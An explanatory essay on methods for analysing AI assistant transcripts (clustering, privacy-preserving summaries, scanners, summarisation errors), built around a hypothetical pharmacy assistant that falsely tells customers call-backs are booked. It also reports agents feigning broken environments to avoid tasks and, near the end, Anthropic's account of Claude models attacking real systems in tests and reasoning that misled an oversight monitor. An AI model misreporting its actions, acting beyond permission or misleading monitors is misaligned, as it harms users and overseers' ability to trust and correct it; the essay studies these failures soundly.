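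Small wording choices affect the numbers too. The prompt about paid work asked the model to choose between "likely part of work" and "likely not part of work", and gave "does ice reduce pimples?" as an example of the latter. A beautician might ask that at work. The model has to guess, as a person would, but the researchers reported similar overall results when they let it answer "uncertain". The pharmacy staff could run the same test on their own categories with little effort.

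Different sets of categories can also give different impressions of the same messages without either being wrong. When ChatGPT messages were sorted by topic, the most common uses were practical guidance, writing and seeking information. When they were sorted by what the user wanted, 49% asked for information or advice, 40% asked the model to produce something and 11% only expressed a view or feeling.

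Comparisons between companies are harder still. Chatterji and colleagues found that 4.2% of ChatGPT messages concerned programming, compared with 33% of work-related Claude conversations in an earlier Anthropic study. They attribute the gap partly to differences between the two products' users. But the percentages also have different denominators, because the Anthropic study counted only conversations that might involve a task from somebody's job.

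### Scanners for one signal

Dubois and colleagues describe how they built a scanner for refusals after their keyword search had let them down. They had a model assign each transcript to one of four categories:

- no refusal, where the agent made an honest attempt at the task
- partial refusal, where it objected but still made real progress
- indirect refusal, where it avoided the task without saying so
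- critical refusal, where it kept refusing and never tried

They had the scanner read each transcript to the end because a model may refuse at first and comply later. They had considered stopping at the first refusal to save time. They tried the scanner on ten transcripts, then on another ten. Sometimes it started doing the cybersecurity exercise itself instead of grading it, so they made the instructions clearer. Later they noticed that some agents gave up and claimed that the task was impossible or the environment broken, and they widened the definition of indirect refusal to include this. The number of refusals in the final results therefore partly reflects a clause they added along the way.

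The pharmacy's definition needs the same kind of attention. A scanner that looks for a promised call-back with no request to the booking system would find all 50 of the phantom call-backs if it made no mistakes. But suppose that next month the assistant sends a request, gets an error back, and tells the customer that everything is booked. The transcript contains a request, so the scanner would pass it, and the customer would still wait for a call that never comes. The staff should look for a confirmation from the booking system instead. They could use these categories:

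- call-back promised and confirmed by the system
- call-back promised, no request sent
- call-back promised, request failed
- call-back offered but not promised
- something else, with an explanation

A program can do much of this work. Tool calls have a fixed structure, so a few lines of code can find every booking request and the reply to it. A model is needed only to judge whether the assistant's words amounted to a promise. The model should see all the assistant's messages, since an assistant might promise a callback early on and book it ten messages later.

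Dubois and colleagues recommend giving the scanner examples of what counts and what doesn't, and having it write out its reasoning before its verdict. They also advise making it cite the relevant lines, because scanners sometimes report things that clearly aren't there. Staff can check a cited line in seconds. An "other" category also helps, because it gives the model somewhere to put cases the designers hadn't thought of.

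The analyst can ask the model for a yes-or-no answer, a choice from a set of categories, a count, a rating on a scale or a comparison between two transcripts. Counts and ratings can be less informative than they look, because models often bunch their scores around a few values and may be less reliable at counting than at answering yes or no. Models also tend to overlook things in the middle of long transcripts. Splitting a transcript into parts helps, but makes it harder to spot a contradiction between the beginning and the end. Much of this advice comes from informal experience, as Dubois and colleagues say. A firm that changes the model behind a scanner has to test the scanner again.

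### The designs side by side

| Design | What it can discover | What it can count | Can a reader get back to a transcript? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering, as in Clio | Topics nobody listed, if enough conversations share them and the facet question brings them out | Conversations in each cluster, though several clusters may cover one subject | Only authorised staff can |
| Hierarchical summarisation | Patterns across one user's interactions, or across another group the analyst chooses | Reports in each harm tier; little else, as the findings are in prose | Yes, through the cited interactions |
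| Fixed categories | Nothing outside the list, apart from a growing "other" share | The share of each category, comparable from month to month | Possible, since each label belongs to one message, but OpenAI's researchers had no access to the text |
| Scanner | Variants of one defined signal, if there is an "other" category | Transcripts with the signal | Yes, down to the line if the scanner cites it |

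Firms can combine these methods. Clio already does, running a small fixed-category classifier, its concern score, alongside the clustering. The pharmacy might cluster one month's conversations to see what customers talk about, turn the useful clusters into a fixed list for monthly figures, and write scanners for anything that could hurt someone. The scanner for phantom call-backs takes the least work, but staff would think of writing it only if an earlier step had turned up a suspicious case or a customer had complained.

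The accuracy of each design is a separate matter, and the published figures come from different tests, so they don't produce a simple ranking.

### Formal privacy guarantees

Clio's privacy depends on one model following an instruction to leave out personal details and another model noticing when it hasn't. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, object that this may work with today's models and fail with the next version. They wanted a mathematical guarantee, and built their system at Google around *differential privacy*. Roughly, this means that someone who sees the output can't reliably tell whether any particular conversation was in the data, as *CLIOPATRA* explains it. More exactly, a system M is differentially private if, for any two collections x and x′ that differ by one conversation and any set of possible outputs E,

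Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

When ε and δ are close to zero, adding or removing a conversation hardly changes the chance of any result. A larger ε allows a bigger difference and so gives weaker protection.

Urania starts as Clio does, by summarising and embedding each conversation. It then finds cluster centres with a version of k-means that adds random noise, and drops any cluster whose size, after noise is added, falls below a threshold. It samples conversations from each remaining cluster, and a model picks up to five keywords for each conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts, keeps the most frequent keywords, and has a model write the cluster's description from those alone. Because that model isn't given the conversations or their summaries, it can't repeat a private detail from them.

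The keyword list becomes one of the analyst's main choices. If "call-back" isn't on the pharmacy's list, the description of the call-back cluster will have to use words like "pharmacist" and "appointment". The noise can also push an empty cluster past the size threshold by chance. Urania then gives that cluster random keywords, so the output can describe a topic that no conversation was about.

To measure how much Urania's privacy guarantee degrades its summaries, Liu and colleagues compared it with Simple-Clio, a simplified version of Clio that they built because Anthropic hadn't released Clio's code. Simple-Clio clusters a single summary of each conversation and leaves out the other facets. They published its pseudocode and prompts. They ran both systems on LMSYS-Chat-1M with Gemini 2.0 Flash and checked how many of the topics in Simple-Clio's summaries also appeared in Urania's. With the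 noise switched off, the score was 0.907. At the weakest privacy setting it was 0.723, with about 3,700 clusters, and at the strictest it was 0.078, with about 300.

The trade-off is even worse than it appears from these scores. The ε values for the separate steps add up to 17 at the weakest setting, if the keyword list is included. Since e^17 is about 24 million, one conversation could make some outputs 24 million times as likely without breaking the guarantee, which makes it a very weak one. That's a worst case, and the real leakage may be tiny, but the formal guarantee was the reason for building the system. At the strictest setting the total is 5 and the factor about 150, which is still loose, and more than nine-tenths of the topics are lost. Liu and colleagues blame much of the loss on their clustering algorithm, which puts some centres where there are few or no conversations, so a better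 algorithm might keep more. They also couldn't tell which topics had disappeared. The guarantee covers one conversation at a time, so a person with fifty conversations gets weaker protection.

Google has nevertheless used Urania on a live product. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) applies it to conversations in which people asked Nano Banana, Google's image model, to create or edit pictures. The researchers needed such a method because they couldn't look at the images or the conversations. As evidence of Urania's quality, they report that evaluators preferred its summaries to non-private ones. The evaluator in the original tests was a language model, which chose Urania's summaries in 62% to 70% of comparisons. When it scored the two kinds of summary separately from 1 to 5, both averaged below 1.4.

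## Patterns the brief leaves out

The pharmacy's 50 phantom call-backs can drop out at any step between the transcripts and the brief. A summary may omit the promise, or the facet may be about something else. The cases may end up scattered over many clusters, in a cluster too small to keep, or under a label too broad to reveal them. These losses have different causes, so preventing one may not prevent the others.

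### What summaries drop

In 2024, Tamkin and colleagues compared 200 conversations with the summaries Claude had written of them. Half the conversations were random, and 93% of those had accurate summaries. Most of the failures were in long conversations on several topics, where the summary sometimes left out requests the user had made, though it usually kept the more harmful ones. This helps a safety team but not the pharmacy, because a promised call-back looks harmless. If a customer asks about opening hours, a prescription and a rash, and the assistant promises a call about the rash, the summary might mention only the prescription.

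Later models still leave out a good deal. In *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 28 models to summarise 1,800 conversations from six settings, including customer service, healthcare and meetings, with no further instructions. Gemini 3 Pro listed the key facts that a summary of each conversation should include, then reviewed its list, and four of the researchers decided whether to keep the facts it had withdrawn. Another model measured each summary's *completeness*, the share of key facts it included, and its *faithfulness*, the share of its statements that the conversation supported.

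GPT-5's summaries were the most complete overall, with 81.7% of the key facts, while the least complete model's contained 42.2%. Yet every model scored above 90% for faithfulness. The gap between completeness and faithfulness was widest in long conversations. The meetings averaged about 10,000 tokens, and GPT-4o's summaries of them contained 36.5% of the key facts. But 97.6% of the statements in those summaries were supported, so someone who checked only for false statements would have found very little wrong.

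The pharmacy's conversations are more like the customer service ones, which were much shorter. GPT-5 included 91.1% of the key facts from those conversations, which had about ten each, so it still left out nearly one per conversation. But which facts count as "key" is a matter of judgement, and when the researchers ruled on the withdrawn facts, they agreed least about customer service.

Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Spot the BlindSpots*, studied which kinds of content go missing. They had 20 models summarise 2,500 real calls to contact centres. GPT-4o then labelled each turn of the call and each statement in the summary along 15 dimensions, such as topic, urgency and what the agent did. *Coverage* is the share of the call's labels that also appear in the summary. If an agent asked questions, reassured the customer and gave instructions, and the summary mentions only the questions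 and instructions, its coverage of agent actions is two-thirds.

Average coverage was 80.7%. Nearly every summary reflected both speakers, but coverage was only 67.5% for agent actions and 53.7% for entity types, such as case numbers and callback numbers. Coverage of agent actions matters most to a firm looking for faults in its assistant, although the labels describe ordinary behaviour like informing and empathising, not false promises.

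These figures could overstate the problem, because the summaries were on average about a twenty-fourth of the length of the calls and had to omit a lot, some of it rightly. They could also understate it, because coverage counts each label only once, so a summary that mentions one of four phone numbers gets full credit for phone numbers. All the calls were in English, and a model did the labelling, though it matched people's labels 93.7% of the time in a separate check.

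Asking another model to grade the summaries would not have revealed much of this. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues' judge model gave the summaries an average of 4.64 out of 5, and its scores were only moderately related to coverage.

A complete and faithful summary could also hide a phantom call-back, where the assistant promises a call but never sends a booking request. The sentence "The assistant said a pharmacist would ring" is true and would probably count as a key fact. The summarising model will mention the missing request only if it compares the promise with the tool calls.

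### What the facet leaves out

Clio's request facet makes that comparison very unlikely. The prompt tells the model to avoid mentioning the chatbot and begins the model's answer with "The user's overall request for the assistant is to". The model therefore has to complete a sentence about the user, whatever it has detected about the assistant's behaviour. One example in the prompt mentions that a user needed several attempts to get the right answer, so a summary could occasionally include a remark about the assistant. But with this facet, the staff should expect the summaries to record none of the 50 false assurances.

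*LOGOS* (Pi, Yang and Nguyen, 2025) describes the same problem in a set of 316 wrong solutions to school maths problems. Two existing tools, GraphRAG and LightRAG, couldn't identify what kinds of mistake the model had made. Both begin by extracting the things named in a text and the relationships between them, which discards the information about reasoning mistakes before anyone asks for it.

Pi and colleagues also warn against clustering raw records of agents' work by their embeddings. This tends to group runs by task, which separates a coordination failure in a programming job from the same failure in a data analysis job. They recommend having a model first state why each run failed, then clustering those statements.

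A customer's reaction usually wouldn't reveal a phantom call-back, since the customer has no reason to doubt the assistant until the call doesn't come. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) has a category for such cases, in which something went wrong but the user didn't notice and may even have thanked the assistant. A facet about complaints or frustration would miss most of them.

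### Two cases in each of 25 clusters

Even if the staff choose a facet that records the false assurances of a call-back, the summaries may also mention what each customer was asking about, such as antibiotics or children's ibuprofen. If the algorithm then groups the summaries mainly by medicine, the 50 false assurances might be spread across 25 clusters of 100 conversations each, with two in each cluster.

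A model names each cluster after reading a sample of its summaries. If it reads 20 of the 100, the probability that it sees neither case is

(80/100) × (79/99) ≈ 0.64

The first fraction is the chance that one case is among the 80 unread summaries, and the second is the chance that the other case is unread too. So the model has about a 36% chance of seeing at least one phantom call-back in a given cluster. Clio's labelling model reads 50 summaries from each cluster, which raises the chance to about 75%.

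Even with 20 summaries per cluster, the model would probably receive about ten of the 50 cases across all 25 clusters. But it names each cluster separately. Its input would include at least one case for about nine clusters, and both cases for only about one. It would therefore never receive more than two cases at a time, and nothing in its input would show that there were 50.

The model would also be unlikely to mention the ones it saw, because Clio's cluster names have to reflect most of the summaries. Reading all 100 would not change this, because 98 of them would be about something else.

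### Small clusters and broad labels

The staff could avoid the scattering with a facet that records only whether the assistant's claims were true. The 50 cases might then form their own cluster. But if the pharmacy's privacy rule required at least 100 conversations per cluster, the program would discard that cluster. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that their own privacy measures may keep them from identifying some important clusters.

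Other designs set minimum sizes for other reasons. Pi and colleagues wanted labels that would apply to many documents, so their system merges any label that occurs fewer than six times into a broader one or drops it. Fifty phantom call-backs would meet that minimum if the model described them all the same way. But a random sample of 5,000 conversations would include only two or three of them, and the label would disappear.

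If the minimum has to stay, the program can at least report how many conversations it discarded, and someone with access can look through the discarded clusters. Reporting the number takes almost no effort, and readers can then see that the brief doesn't cover the whole sample.

Broad labels also hide conversations, even though the totals still count them. Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on artificial conversations whose topics they already knew, and it put a significant share of the questions about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues". As they note, this is technically correct, but someone interested in geopolitics probably wouldn't think to open that category. They also reviewed clusters of conversations that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. Among the inaccurate titles, the most common fault was describing the harm too generically.

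*LOGOS* gives some idea of how much detail broad labels lose. Pi and colleagues used a model to rate, from 0 to 1, how well a set of labels captured the important aspects of a document. Averaged over their datasets, detailed labels written for individual documents scored 0.67, while a method that kept only high-level labels scored 0.46. But only about a fifth of the detailed labels fitted any document in a fresh set, compared with 92% of the high-level ones, so detailed labels are nearly useless for counting. Their own system scored 0.57 on detail, and its labels fitted fresh documents almost as often as the high-level ones. The detail scores are rough, since they correlated at about 0.7 with people's scores in a check on 50 documents.

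### Failure types missing from a model-made list

Pi and colleagues also compared their system's output with a list made by experts who had read records to study why groups of AI agents fail at shared tasks. Six of the experts had each spent more than 20 hours on 200 records, and their list had 17 entries. The system produced 30 clusters from records of the same kind. A model matched the clusters to the experts' list, and the researchers checked the matches by hand.

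In the best configuration, the clusters covered 15 of the 17 entries, or 88.2%. The average over all configurations was 80.4%, so three or four entries were usually missing. That's impressive for a process that needs so little expert time, but the test was fairly generous. An entry counted as found if it matched any of the 30 clusters, and three of the 17 were broad headings that contained the other 14. Two of those 14 appear in the published comparison under names from an unrelated dataset of start-up pitch videos, and one of them has no cluster beside it. The true score may be a little lower.

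The best configuration missed "conversation reset" and "information withholding". Withholding may be especially hard to find because it leaves no text behind, so a reader has to notice that a message is missing. A phantom call-back is similar, since the evidence is a missing booking request. One missed entry is weak evidence for a general rule, but it's a reason for the pharmacy not to assume that a model will detect missing actions as readily as rude replies.

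Everything on the experts' list was also common enough for them to find in a few hundred records, so a fault that occurs in one conversation in 2,000 would be a harder test.

### Patterns across accounts and over time

Some faults can't be seen in any single conversation. A customer might ask for a call from the pharmacist, not get one, and come back the next day to ask when it will come. The first summary would describe a request for a call-back and the second a question about its timing, and both would look routine. A reader would suspect a fault only if they knew that both conversations came from the same customer, and a system designed for privacy may not keep that link.

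The brief leaves out timing in a similar way. If the booking system failed for an afternoon, neither the summaries of what customers wanted nor the monthly total for each cluster would show it. Clio can show how a cluster changes over time, but this helps only if the facet captured the fault and the affected conversations are in the same cluster.

Clustering can also reveal things that a person reading transcripts one at a time would miss, such as the spam network that Anthropic removed. Some of the coordinated abuse Clio found used formats that would have evaded a search for matching text, but Clio grouped the requests because they had similar meanings.

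It worked there because the facet recorded what users requested, the abuse was in those requests, and there were enough of them to form a large cluster. The pharmacy's phantom call-backs are few, and the fault is in the assistant's behaviour. A system could therefore be very good at catching organised spammers and still miss every phantom call-back. Tamkin and colleagues also warn that Clio might miss an abuser who spreads a harmful task over several requests to different models.

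### What a different prompt can repair

A better summary prompt helps, but perhaps less than hoped. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues identified what summaries of contact-centre calls left out, wrote a new prompt that warned against those omissions, and tested it on nine models. Coverage rose by an average of 3.6 percentage points, with gains ranging from 1.5 points for GPT-4.1 mini to 5.9 for Claude Sonnet 4. The models had missed about 19% of the labels, so the new prompt recovered roughly a fifth of what was missing. Most of the summaries also became longer, and the judge model scored them slightly lower, so a firm that chose its prompt by such scores might have kept the old one.

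They could write that prompt because they already knew what the summaries were leaving out. The pharmacy's staff can do the same for any fault they have thought of. *Towards Automated Error Discovery* (2025) prompts the model for a summary of at most 250 characters that gives more weight to an error if the last message contains one. The pharmacy could ask for the same emphasis on any promise that the tool calls don't support, wherever it occurs in the conversation. A yes-or-no facet would be better still, because the staff could count the answers without relying on an algorithm to group the cases or a model to name them.

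It helps to divide long conversations on several topics before summarising them. *LLM-Guided Lifecycle-Aware Clustering of Multi-Turn Customer Support Conversations* (2026) describes a method that splits each support chat into segments, extracts the customer's concerns from them and clusters those concerns. A customer with three problems can then appear in three clusters. The method also assigns new concerns to existing clusters and has a model describe how the clusters change, which makes slow trends easier to see.

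Vague names are the easiest loss to fix. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a study of how AI agents work together, a model described what went wrong in 700 failed runs and then named the resulting clusters. The researchers banned generic words such as "verification", "communicate" and "collaborate" from the names, because otherwise the model might have given quite different failures the same label. They got names like "moved_without_confirming_layout". The pharmacy could ban "enquiry" and "support". But the ban makes a name more specific about what most of the cluster has in common, so the name would still omit two phantom call-backs among 100 conversations.

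Faults that nobody has thought of are harder to find. The staff could ask an open question, as in *The Collaboration Tax*, where the prompt deliberately listed no possible failures. But the researchers in that study already knew that every run had failed, and the pharmacy doesn't know which of its 100,000 conversations did. It could first have a model decide whether anything went wrong in each one, using categories like those in *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions*. This would probably find some unexpected faults, but it would also produce false alarms and miss any failure that the model didn't recognise as one.

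Several of the omissions aren't caused by the prompt. The minimum cluster size is a setting. Connecting two conversations with the same customer requires an account identifier, and finding an afternoon when things went wrong requires timestamps. If the booking requests are in a log that the staff didn't collect, changing the prompt won't recover them.

Tamkin and colleagues make a similar distinction. They think that better models and prompts might reduce misread conversations and overly broad labels, but that Clio's design makes it unsuitable for rare behaviour and unable to capture what happens outside the conversation. Errors in the process or deliberate evasion could also hide a behaviour, so they don't claim that Clio can prove one absent. A firm can measure some of these losses by planting known cases among its transcripts, but this tests only for the kinds of fault the firm has anticipated.

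The pharmacy's transcripts don't record what happens outside the conversation. They may show a promise to call back, a booking request and a confirmation even when the pharmacist never called. To find those cases, the staff would have to compare the promised call-backs with the pharmacists' phone records.

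## Confident readings that are wrong

The pharmacy's brief might mention the call-backs and still mislead its readers, for example with the sentence "The assistant booked call-backs with a pharmacist". This is true for most customers who asked for a call-back but false for 50 of them, and the sentence looks just like the correct ones around it.

### Kinds of false statement

The table gives an invented pharmacy example of each common kind.

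| Kind | In the transcripts | In the brief |
|---|---|---|
| Invented detail | A customer asks whether a branch stocks a cough syrup | A customer wanted cough syrup for her son |
| Wrong speaker | The assistant suggests antihistamines and the customer declines | The customer asked for antihistamines |
| Wrong order | A customer asks for a painkiller, the assistant suggests ibuprofen, and the customer then mentions that she is pregnant | A pregnant customer asked for a painkiller and the assistant suggested ibuprofen |
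| Guessed intent | A customer asks for the maximum daily dose of paracetamol | A customer was worried about having taken too much paracetamol |
| Hedge turned into fact | A customer thinks new tablets may be causing headaches | The tablets gave the customer headaches |
| A few cases turned into "users" | Three customers can't log in | Users struggle to log in |
| Cause asserted from co-occurrence | Conversations with long replies tend to end early | Long replies drive customers away |

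In the pregnancy example, every separate fact is correct, but a reader of the brief would think the assistant had made a dangerous mistake.

Invented detail is probably the most familiar kind of wrong reading. In TechRadar's *I tried Proton's AI Paper Trail tool*, the journalist Silvia Iacovcich uploaded her ChatGPT history to a tool that profiles users with a language model. She found some of the profile strikingly accurate, but the model had made up the section on her family. She could spot this immediately because it was her own family, whereas the pharmacy's staff don't know their customers well enough to catch invented details so easily.

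### Errors in summaries of single conversations

For *DIAL-SUMMER*, Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B, a model from December 2024, summarise 200 conversations between people and an AI assistant. They discarded eight of poor quality, then had two annotators check each remaining summary for ten kinds of error. The researchers settled disagreements.

Five kinds concern the speakers and their turns:

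- wrong turn sequence, where the summary changes the order of the turns
- missed turn, where it doesn't mention a turn at all
- speaker misattribution, where it swaps or confuses the speakers
- speaker identity bias, where it assumes something like a speaker's gender
- viewpoint distortion, where it presents something a speaker said as true

The other five concern the content of a turn:

- wrong linking, where it connects the wrong items, such as an adjective and a noun
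- changed meaning, which includes exaggeration and questions rewritten as statements
- extrinsic conversation, where it adds something nobody said
- extrinsic context, where it adds its own explanation, such as a reason for the request
- missed conversation, where it omits any detail, however small

Ramnath and colleagues count seven of these error types as hallucinations, leaving out viewpoint distortion and the two kinds of omission. At least one hallucination appeared in 70.3% of the summaries. The annotators were strict, though, and an error typically affected only one sentence, or two if the order was wrong.

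Errors in the order of events are the most worrying for anyone judging an assistant. In many cases, the summary took what a user said in answer to a clarifying question and moved it into the original request. In the paper's opening example, a user asks for fun shows to watch, the assistant suggests one on Netflix, and the user replies that they have Peacock instead. According to the summary, the user asked for shows on Peacock and the assistant suggested Netflix, which makes a reasonable first answer look like a failure to listen. Ramnath and colleagues give no separate rate for this pattern.

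A facet for the user's overall request may encourage the same error, because the model has to combine everything the user wanted into one sentence. The error does little harm if the pharmacy wants to know what customers ask for, but it could do a lot if a product team uses the same summaries to decide how well the assistant answers.

Ramnath and colleagues found viewpoint distortion in 20.8% of summaries. For example, a summary might say "The assistant began looking up a recipe" when the transcript shows only that the assistant said it was doing so. A summary could make the same error when the assistant claims to have booked a call-back but hasn't. Ramnath and colleagues consider this acceptable when little is at stake, but a problem in conversations such as those between a bank and its clients. The pharmacy could require summaries to say "The assistant told the customer that it had booked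 a call-back", which is true whether or not the booking exists.

Newer models also make unsupported statements. In the comparison of 28 models by Zhou and colleagues, the customer service conversations supported 95.8% of the statements in GPT-5's summaries. If each summary contained five statements and errors were independent, about 19% of summaries would contain at least one unsupported statement (1 − 0.958^5), though many of these statements would be trivial. Overall, GPT-5 was no more faithful than GPT-4o. Models that reason before answering included more of the key facts but were no more faithful, and one version of Qwen3 was less faithful with reasoning (93.9%) than without it (95.3%).

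Evidence from a narrower task is more encouraging. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports no hallucinations or distortions from GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in 75 answers to questions about research papers. By the rule of three, the true error rate could still be as high as about 4%. The smaller GPT-5 Nano made seven such errors, some of which affected its judgement of how strong a paper's evidence was. This difference could matter because firms often use a small model to read each conversation, since it's cheap.

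A second model won't reliably catch the mistakes. Ramnath and colleagues asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to identify the summaries that contained hallucinations. The models' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on summaries with and without the error, was 67% and 68%, against 50% for guessing. For changed meaning alone, it was 55% and 52%. Smaller specialised checkers have trouble with conversation too. Sung, Kandula and colleagues (2026) found in *SAUCE* that their checker often accepted statements with the wrong speaker or tense. For example, when speaker A said that "he" acts in the sitcom *Murphy Brown*, the checker accepted the claim that A acts in it.

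### From a few cases to "users"

Summaries of scientific papers are a good test of overgeneralisation because researchers usually state whom they studied. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for three changes: from a finding about particular participants to a claim about a whole category, from past tense to present, and from description to recommendation.

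One abstract reported that, among women who had had diabetes in pregnancy, each additional healthy factor "was associated with an incrementally lower risk of type 2 diabetes". ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy lifestyle choice "significantly lowers the risk". Peters and Chin-Yee list this as a change of tense, but the new wording also turns an association into a cause.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalised conclusion. When simply asked to summarise them, ChatGPT-4o included one in 65 summaries and Llama 3.3 70B in 89. In a separate comparison on full articles, model summaries had almost five times the odds of containing a generalised conclusion as summaries by expert writers for a medical journal's digest.

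Some of the study's other conclusions are less secure. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude because its summaries didn't differ significantly from the originals, but 40 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's summaries contained a generalised conclusion, twice as many as the abstracts did. They also report that newer models tended to do worse, but with the same simple request and medical abstracts, the older GPT-4 Turbo produced 50 such summaries, compared with 46 from DeepSeek and 41 from ChatGPT-4.5. A change from "did not increase" to "does not increase" may also be only a matter of style.

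The most important result for prompt writers is that an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion. DeepSeek's count of such conclusions rose from 46 to 87, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. This result comes from only one wording, so it doesn't show that every such instruction does harm, but the pharmacy shouldn't assume that adding one will help. Setting the models' temperature, which controls how random their output is, to zero cut the odds by about three-quarters compared with a setting of 0.7.

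*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) reports a related test of 2026 models on writing reports after reading many documents, a task closer to writing a usage brief. The paper calls a conclusion *smoothed* if some of the evidence supports it but it is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole justifies. For each conclusion, one agent searched the cited documents for support, and another searched them for limits and contradictions. A model then scored the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5.

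A score of 3 or more meant the smoothing was material. About a quarter of the conclusions from GPT-5.6 Sol scored that high, compared with 45% to 54% of those from Claude Opus 5.5 and 85% to 93% of those from Gemini Deep Research, depending on the set of questions. Severe cases were much rarer for the first two, at under 3% for Sol and under 9% for Opus 5.5. Since a model did the scoring, these figures are better for comparing the systems than as exact error rates. They suggest that overstatement persists in newer models.

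One of the GPT-5.6 systems opened only 19% of the pages it cited. A model that writes a usage brief can also make claims about text it hasn't read. In Clio, for example, the model that names a cluster reads only a sample of summaries, so it can't tell whether a broad statement holds for the rest.

A model can also treat a lack of evidence as evidence for a conclusion. *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* describes a case in which GPT-5 acknowledged that no randomised trials of an operation existed, but still answered that the operation worked. The model also sometimes confused a lack of evidence for a benefit with evidence of no benefit. The pharmacy's transcripts may contain few complaints about missed call-backs because customers phone the branch instead. A brief that concluded from this that "customers are satisfied with call-backs" would be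 wrong.

### Anthropic's revised account of its incidents

A model's own words can mislead even experienced investigators. When Anthropic first reported in July 2026 that Claude models had broken into real organisations during cybersecurity tests, it described the incidents as closer to operational failures. Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. Anthropic based this explanation on the models' *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, which regularly described the internet as simulated.

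In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation. It wrote that it should have avoided "making such strong claims about what Claude believed" based only on what Claude said it believed. The first analysis was limited because Anthropic had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. It now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and were reckless about the harm they might do.

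After Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package, Anthropic showed separate instances of the model each tool output from the incident without the preceding transcript. These instances classified 79% of the outputs as evidence of a real system. In its reasoning during the incident, the model had clearly done so for only three outputs, about 1%. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the other 27%.

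So Mythos 5 could recognise the signs of a real system when it saw them separately. But the comparison somewhat exaggerates the bias. In the original prompt, the model was told that it had no internet access, which gave it a reason to expect a simulation. The separate instances didn't have that context. Anthropic also asked these instances directly whether each output looked real, while the original model had to raise the question itself.

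Anthropic's experiments with edited transcripts test the July explanation more directly. The researchers used *resampling*, which means they returned to a point in the incident, changed the evidence the model saw, and ran it again from there. They added signs that the system was real just before Mythos 5 committed to uploading the package. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of runs, much as before. If it had gone ahead only because it thought the target was simulated, it should have done so less often after the change.

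It did fall when the evidence was unambiguous. After the researchers added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do it. The model's beliefs about what was real therefore did affect its actions, so the July explanation was partly right. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading.

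The model's answers also changed over the course of the incident. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to the plan, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might. The share fell to about 15% by action 250, and was near zero when the model published the package more than a thousand actions later. An investigator who asked only at that point might have concluded that the possibility had never occurred to the model. Near the end of the run, the share rose again to around 30%.

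The July explanation did not fit the other two incidents equally well. Claude Opus 4.7 had openly described its target as a real website with real users, and its important mistake was assuming that the exercise allowed the attack. When researchers added a record showing that the company had existed for years, the share of runs in which the model engaged with the site fell only from 69% to 67%. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the share to 23%.

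An internal research model came closer to the July account. It tested whether the internet was real, decided it was a replica, and stopped its attack after it recognised a real company. But in its reasoning, the model had read only 31% of the evidence from that testing period as real, while a separate instance shown each piece alone read 66% as real. The transcript had also recorded an unusually good outcome. When Anthropic reran it from the point where the model had stopped, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs.

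Anthropic relied heavily on models to classify the outputs of these experiments and couldn't check them all by hand, so it has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in any single percentage. That caution seems right, but a slightly miscalibrated classifier is unlikely to explain a change from 11% to 88%.

If the pharmacy's assistant writes "I've booked your call-back" and there is no request in the log, staff can tell that the statement was false. A brief that says the assistant "believed" it had made the booking, or "lied" about it, goes further than the evidence.

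### A monitor persuaded by the model's reasoning

Anthropic also tested whether an automated monitor would have caught the incidents. The monitor uses Claude Opus 4.8 to read transcripts after the event, and a second stage filters what it flags. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions and would probably have missed the incident. Mythos 5's chain of thought repeatedly described the environment as simulated, which led the monitor to classify the activity as allowed. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left the user's messages, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

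Removing the reasoning every time can cause a scanner to miss real incidents. With the internal research model, the monitor would probably have missed the incident if the model's reasoning hadn't mentioned the harm. The tool calls and results alone didn't trigger a flag, perhaps because the harm was hard to see in them. A firm could run its scanner both with and without the reasoning, then have someone read the transcripts where the two verdicts differ.

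The pharmacy may not keep any chain of thought, but the assistant's messages to customers can mislead a summarising model in the same way. If a message cheerfully confirms a time and a pharmacist's name, the model may report a booking that was never made. The program that looks for bookings in the tool calls should therefore run first.

### Fluent prose and stated confidence

A person who has read three complaints usually writes about them more cautiously than someone who has read 3,000. The model that writes a brief may lack the information to make this adjustment, because it often receives short summaries that leave out the customer's "maybe" and the number of similar cases. It can still turn any of these summaries into a clear, grammatical sentence. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that training may add to the problem, because people who rate models' answers may prefer confident ones, but they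 didn't test this.

Errors in a transcript don't necessarily make its summary look worse. Sung and colleagues had GPT-4o summarise phone calls from transcripts that contained speech recognition and machine translation errors. The summaries' coverage of important facts fell by nearly half, yet over 90% of their statements still passed a faithfulness check. The summaries had become more generic, and they stayed accurate partly because they contained less information. A reader could not tell from such a summary that the transcript was badly garbled.

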